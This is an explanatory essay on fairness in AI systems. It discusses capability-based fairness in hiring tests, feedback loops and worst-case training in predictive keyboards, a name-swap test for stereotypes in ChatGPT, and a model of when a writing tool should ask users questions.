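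Pogge's reply succeeds for the unusable test. The two views may give different answers for an applicant who faces a three-hour test but, because of illness, can concentrate for only 30 minutes at a time. On the capability view, the employer should let her take breaks if the job doesn't require three hours of unbroken concentration. On a simple resource view, she has the same working test as everyone else. Pogge could answer that the time limit is also a design choice that favours some people. But the more closely a resource has to fit its user, the less the two views differ. Lundgard mentions that some philosophers think they never differed much.

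For an employer, the choice between the two views matters less than how both differ from an impact ratio. Both views require someone to find out whether disabled applicants can use the test.

### Has anyone tried it?

None of these proposals for AI appears to have been tried in a deployed system. Lundgard describes the five-step process as hypothetical when applied to hiring, and the company in Ratti and Graves's example is imaginary. London and Heidari write that they don't currently intend for anyone to turn their model into software that checks compliance, and that they expect ethical and technical problems if someone tries.

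The capability approach has a longer record outside machine learning. Sen used it to study differences between men and women in India, and researchers in California used it to map the resources available to residents of low-income neighbourhoods. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a 2019 United Nations plan for AI that reflects the approach in its concern with human rights and the needs of poorer countries. The plan offers guidance to governments and does not test any model.

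The best-known application of the capability approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. To make the index easy to understand and possible for anyone to check, its designers measured what people have achieved instead of what they could choose, counted income, and allowed a high score on one part to offset a low score on another. A government or company that wanted a capability index for hiring software would be under pressure to make the same compromises.

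An employer could start more simply, by asking disabled employees about a test before using it. D.K. was a member of Intuit's Accessibility Team. According to the complaint, she told the team's chair in 2023 that she was concerned HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but she never heard of any changes, and a year later Intuit invited her to take a HireVue interview.

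## Predictive text and chatbots: fairness for people who use language tools

D.K. had to use the interview platform that Intuit chose even though, by her account, it worked badly for her. Most people choose their own phone keyboard or chatbot, and these tools don't determine whether they get a job or a loan. The tools can still work worse for some users than for others, for example by suggesting words they would never use. Dissatisfied users can leave, but then the developer has less of their writing to train the next model on.

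*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies how a modest gap in quality between groups of users can become a large one. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss over everyone's data. A small group has little effect on that average, so the model can work poorly for the group and still look good overall. Some of the group's members then stop using the tool, and the next model learns even less about how the rest write.

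### How a keyboard loses its users

If a group has N users this month and the model's average loss for them is R, next month the group has

N × ν(R) + b

users. Here ν(R) is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new users.

Suppose a predictive keyboard has 900 users who write standard English and 100 who write a minority dialect. Its suggestions are wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 40% of the time for the second, and each group loses the same percentage of its users every month. Ninety new people join the first group each month and ten join the second. The first group stays at 900, while the second falls to 70 after one month and 52 after two, and eventually levels off at 25. If the second group's error rate rises to 60% because the models are retrained on so little of the dialect, the group levels off at about 17.

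Meanwhile, the developer sees the average error rate across all users fall from 13% to about 11%, although nobody is getting better suggestions. A lender's accuracy can rise for a similar reason when its borrowers' prospects get worse.

The loop can start even when the groups are equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model has to pick a single number. Half of its users want −1, half want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from the number they want. Picking zero gives everyone a loss of 1. But once one group makes up 51% of users, picking that group's number minimizes the average loss, which gives its members a loss of 0 and everyone else a loss of 2. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of equal size, starting with a classifier that was accurate for both. Random fluctuations were enough to set off the loop, and after 500 rounds of retraining one group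 had almost disappeared from the data.

The loop depends on people being free to leave. If an employer requires a particular interview platform, applicants can't switch to another, so the platform can serve some of them badly without the developer seeing a drop in users that would signal the problem.

### Training for the worst case

The proposed remedy is called distributionally robust optimisation. The developer first chooses the smallest group it wants to protect, say 10% of users. Training then minimises the model's worst-case average loss instead of its ordinary average loss. The worst case is the highest average loss that can result from counting some examples more heavily and others less, within a limit.

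Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit wide enough that the opponent can put all the weight on any group that makes up at least 10% of users. The worst-case average is therefore at least as high as the average loss of any such group, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on each group's average loss. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, or even which groups exist. This is useful for keyboards, since their makers seldom ask users about dialect.

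In practice, the method minimises the average of

max(ℓ − η, 0)²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a cut-off. If η is 1, losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. Improving the suggestions for somebody who already gets good ones has no effect on the total, while reducing the largest losses has a big effect. In the simulation, ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, but the worst-case method kept its accuracy at around 80%.

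Hashimoto and colleagues present this method as an application of Rawls's difference principle, with accuracy as the resource to be shared out. They accept that it inherits the standard objections to Rawls, such as extreme aversion to risk. A more practical weakness is that it protects whoever has the highest losses. If a tenth of the keyboard's users are careless typists, spread across both dialects, training may concentrate on their typos rather than the minority dialect. Somebody who deliberately typed nonsense could have the same effect. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

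### Retyping other people's tweets

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the worst-case method on a keyboard that suggests the next word. They used 366,361 tweets in what they call African-American English and Standard-American English. Blodgett and colleagues had earlier estimated which tweets came from African American users and which from white American users. Hashimoto and colleagues mixed the two kinds of English in five proportions, from 10% to 90% African-American English. They trained one simple model on each mixture with ordinary training and another with the worst-case method, which made ten keyboards in all.

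They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each combination of keyboard and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the keyboard's help, rated the task from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use such suggestions in their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink over time. In African American English, the worst-case method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly in standard English.

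However, nobody asked the workers whether they spoke African American English. They were copying strangers' tweets, and nobody in the experiment gave up a keyboard. The results are decent evidence that the method makes text in the dialect easier to type, but much weaker evidence about what its speakers want.

### Do speakers want better predictions?

Lundgard makes this criticism and adds a broader one, that accuracy is the wrong measure. Some speakers of African American English may well want better predictions, because messaging apps often mark their words as misspelled. Others may not, because people sometimes use a dialect to resist the dominant way of speaking and show solidarity, and might feel that a company's keyboard was appropriating it. Accurate suggestions could also cause stereotype threat, the worry that one is about to confirm a stereotype about one's group, and a speaker who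 found the suggestions insulting would be worse off with more of them.

The experiment supports part of this. The workers' comments suggested that they cared more about the keyboard completing slang than completing common words. Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that their training loss did not quite match what people valued.

This objection limits what the method can achieve but doesn't refute it. The formula works with any measurable loss, so a developer could replace prediction errors with ratings from people who speak the dialect, and the method would then protect those with the worst ratings. But no way of weighting the data can correct for an insult that nobody has recorded. Some of what matters is also outside the prediction model. A keyboard could predict both dialects equally well while its spelling checker still pressures one group to change how they write by marking their words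 as mistakes.

Lundgard concludes that the researchers misapplied Rawls's theory, since Rawls put equal liberties and fair opportunity before the difference principle, and his primary goods include far more than accuracy. It is also doubtful that a theory about the justice of a whole society should govern the design of a messaging app. Lundgard would begin by asking self-identified speakers of the dialect which capabilities matter to them. He suggests that they might choose an enjoyable experience and the ability to contest or customise the predictions. Letting speakers customise the predictions is a good answer to the disagreement among them, because each could decide whether to have suggestions in the dialect.

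### Swapping names in a chatbot

Researchers can check whether a keyboard suggested the word the user wanted. When a chatbot writes a story, explains a rash or improves a cover letter, there is usually no yes-or-no decision whose rates they could compare between groups. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to measure fairness in ChatGPT. The paper distinguishes fairness to the user, which it calls first-person fairness, from fairness to people whom a model ranks or assesses, such as job applicants.

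ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time of the test it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The test had three steps.

1. Take the first message of a real chat and have ChatGPT answer it again under different stored names, such as a typical woman's name and a typical man's name.
2. Ask another model, GPT-4o, whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would express a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o doesn't see which answer went with which name.
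3. Subtract the rate of pairs that run against the stereotype from the rate of pairs that fit it.

The third step is necessary because a chatbot's answers vary even when the request stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men get teaching projects. For a randomly chosen woman and man, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that she gets teaching projects and he gets engineering projects, and a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of the reverse. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net rate of 20%.

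That is also the difference between 60% and 40%. When there are only two kinds of answer, the net rate is therefore the gap that must be zero under demographic parity. So a criterion designed for yes-or-no decisions can also apply to a chatbot, but only after someone has decided which differences between answers are harmful.

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models on about 1.1 million messages covering 66 common tasks. On random messages in English, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings by GPT-4o showed no significant differences in answer quality between genders or races. Four models had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards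 preferred answers, than before it.

Even a rate below 0.1% can matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly since a woman who gets teaching projects can't see what a man would have got. The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. When people rated a sample of the same pairs, their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.

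All of these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are not evidence about current ones.

The bigger limitation is that the test changes the name but keeps the message the same. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions in standard English and 80% of the same questions in African American English. Swapping names would not reveal this gap, which is the kind Hashimoto and colleagues studied, because every name would be paired with the same wording. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect bias related to how people write or what they write about. They cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 was less accurate when a profile described the user as having little education or limited English.

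### When the same answer is wrong

Treating users alike is sometimes a mistake. If a 55-year-old asks which cancer screenings to get, a good answer usually includes breast screening for a woman but not for a man. A chatbot that gave every user the men's list would pass the name test, but it would leave breast screening out of its answers to women.

Eloundou and colleagues see a case both for ignoring users' names and for adapting to them. Names don't reliably reveal anyone's gender or race, but a chatbot that adapts its answers to likely differences may be more useful on average. The same kind of guess can be helpful in one conversation and insulting in another. Their harmful-stereotype ratings were generally lower for race than for gender, except in restaurant recommendations, where ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to somebody because of an Asian-sounding name.

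A bank can debate which fairness criterion suits its loans, but a chatbot's developer would have to settle that question for every task users might think of. Eloundou and colleagues mention an argument by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues that a fair language model is impossible. It is hard to see how one model could be fair by every standard in every use, but a developer can still compare two models on a single task. A lower rate of stereotypes in stories is an improvement even if the model isn't fair in general.

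In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say in advance what a fair outcome is for a system with so many uses, but that one can specify steps for the providers who supply it and the deployers who put it to a particular use. This division of responsibility is sensible because a deployer knows much more about its own users than the provider does. But following the steps can't replace checking the results. Amsterdam took many of the right steps with Smart Check and still found problems once it tried the model on real applications.

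### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot could also ask the person who wants to know about screening whether they are a man or a woman. But answering questions takes effort, and few people would answer ten of them to get a short email. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use a mathematical model to study when a question is worth the effort.

In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about the result. Most users belong roughly to one of two types with opposite tastes, though individuals depart from their type here and there. The tool asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest from what it knows about users in general. If B of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

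U = n − k − B,

so answering a question costs as much as getting one wrong detail. The tool then tries to maximise a social welfare function, essentially

W = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ U^(1−γ),

where γ (gamma) is the degree of aversion to inequality. This is much the same function that Heidari and colleagues used, with 1 − γ in place of their α. W is the sum of everyone's utility when γ is 0 and twice the sum of the square roots when γ is ½, and it approaches maximin as γ grows.

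Suppose Ana and Ben want help with an email that has nine details to settle. Ana likes long, polite emails, as most users do. Ben likes short, direct ones and disagrees with her about eight of the nine details. If the tool writes for the majority without asking anything, it gets every detail right for Ana but only one right for Ben. Asking whether the email should open with a greeting would reveal which type each of them is, and the only mistake left would be the one detail on which Ben agrees with Ana. Suppose for now that they hate being interrupted, so that being asked the question is as bad for each of them as four wrong details.

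| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum (γ = 0) | W when γ = ½ | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| One question | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 4 |

A tool that maximises the sum doesn't ask, but one with moderate aversion to inequality does.

If asking a question counts as one wrong detail, as it usually does in the model, Ana would get 8 and Ben 7, so even the sum would favour asking. But if there are nine users like Ana for every one like Ben, the sum is 82 without the question and 79 with it. Ben then gets a bad email because there are too few people like him, which is also why the dialect writers lost out. With γ at ½, asking scores slightly higher, 56.2 against 56. Park and colleagues find that, in general, when one type of user is rare enough, a tool that maximises total utility asks nothing and regularly fails the minority.

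In the model, the best number of questions can rise at first as γ, the aversion to inequality, increases, and then fall back to zero. The worst-off users are those for whom every guess is wrong. Their utility is 0 however many questions the tool asks, because each question lowers their utility as much as the wrong guess it prevents. Asking more questions leaves fewer guesses, so it is more likely that all of them are wrong. A tool designed to help only the worst-off therefore asks nothing and hedges by mixing details from both types. This makes sense when each detail counts separately, but a real email that was half formal and half blunt might not please anyone.

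The result also depends on how much a question counts relative to a wrong guess. Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The tool had to identify each person's top two. They counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four when γ was 0, nine when it was 5, and all ten when it was 10. With that weighting, asking about all ten kinds leaves each person with a utility of 7, so nobody ends up at zero.

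The tool in the model asks people about details but never asks which type they are, partly because they may not want to reveal that. A keyboard could likewise ask whether to stop underlining a particular word, without asking about the user's race or dialect. If it saved the answer, it would need to ask only once.

Park and colleagues assume that answering a question is equally burdensome for everyone, though they note that this is unrealistic. People who struggle with written English may find a question far more tiring than Ana does. If these people also tend to have unusual preferences, extra questions will be hardest on some of the users they are meant to help.
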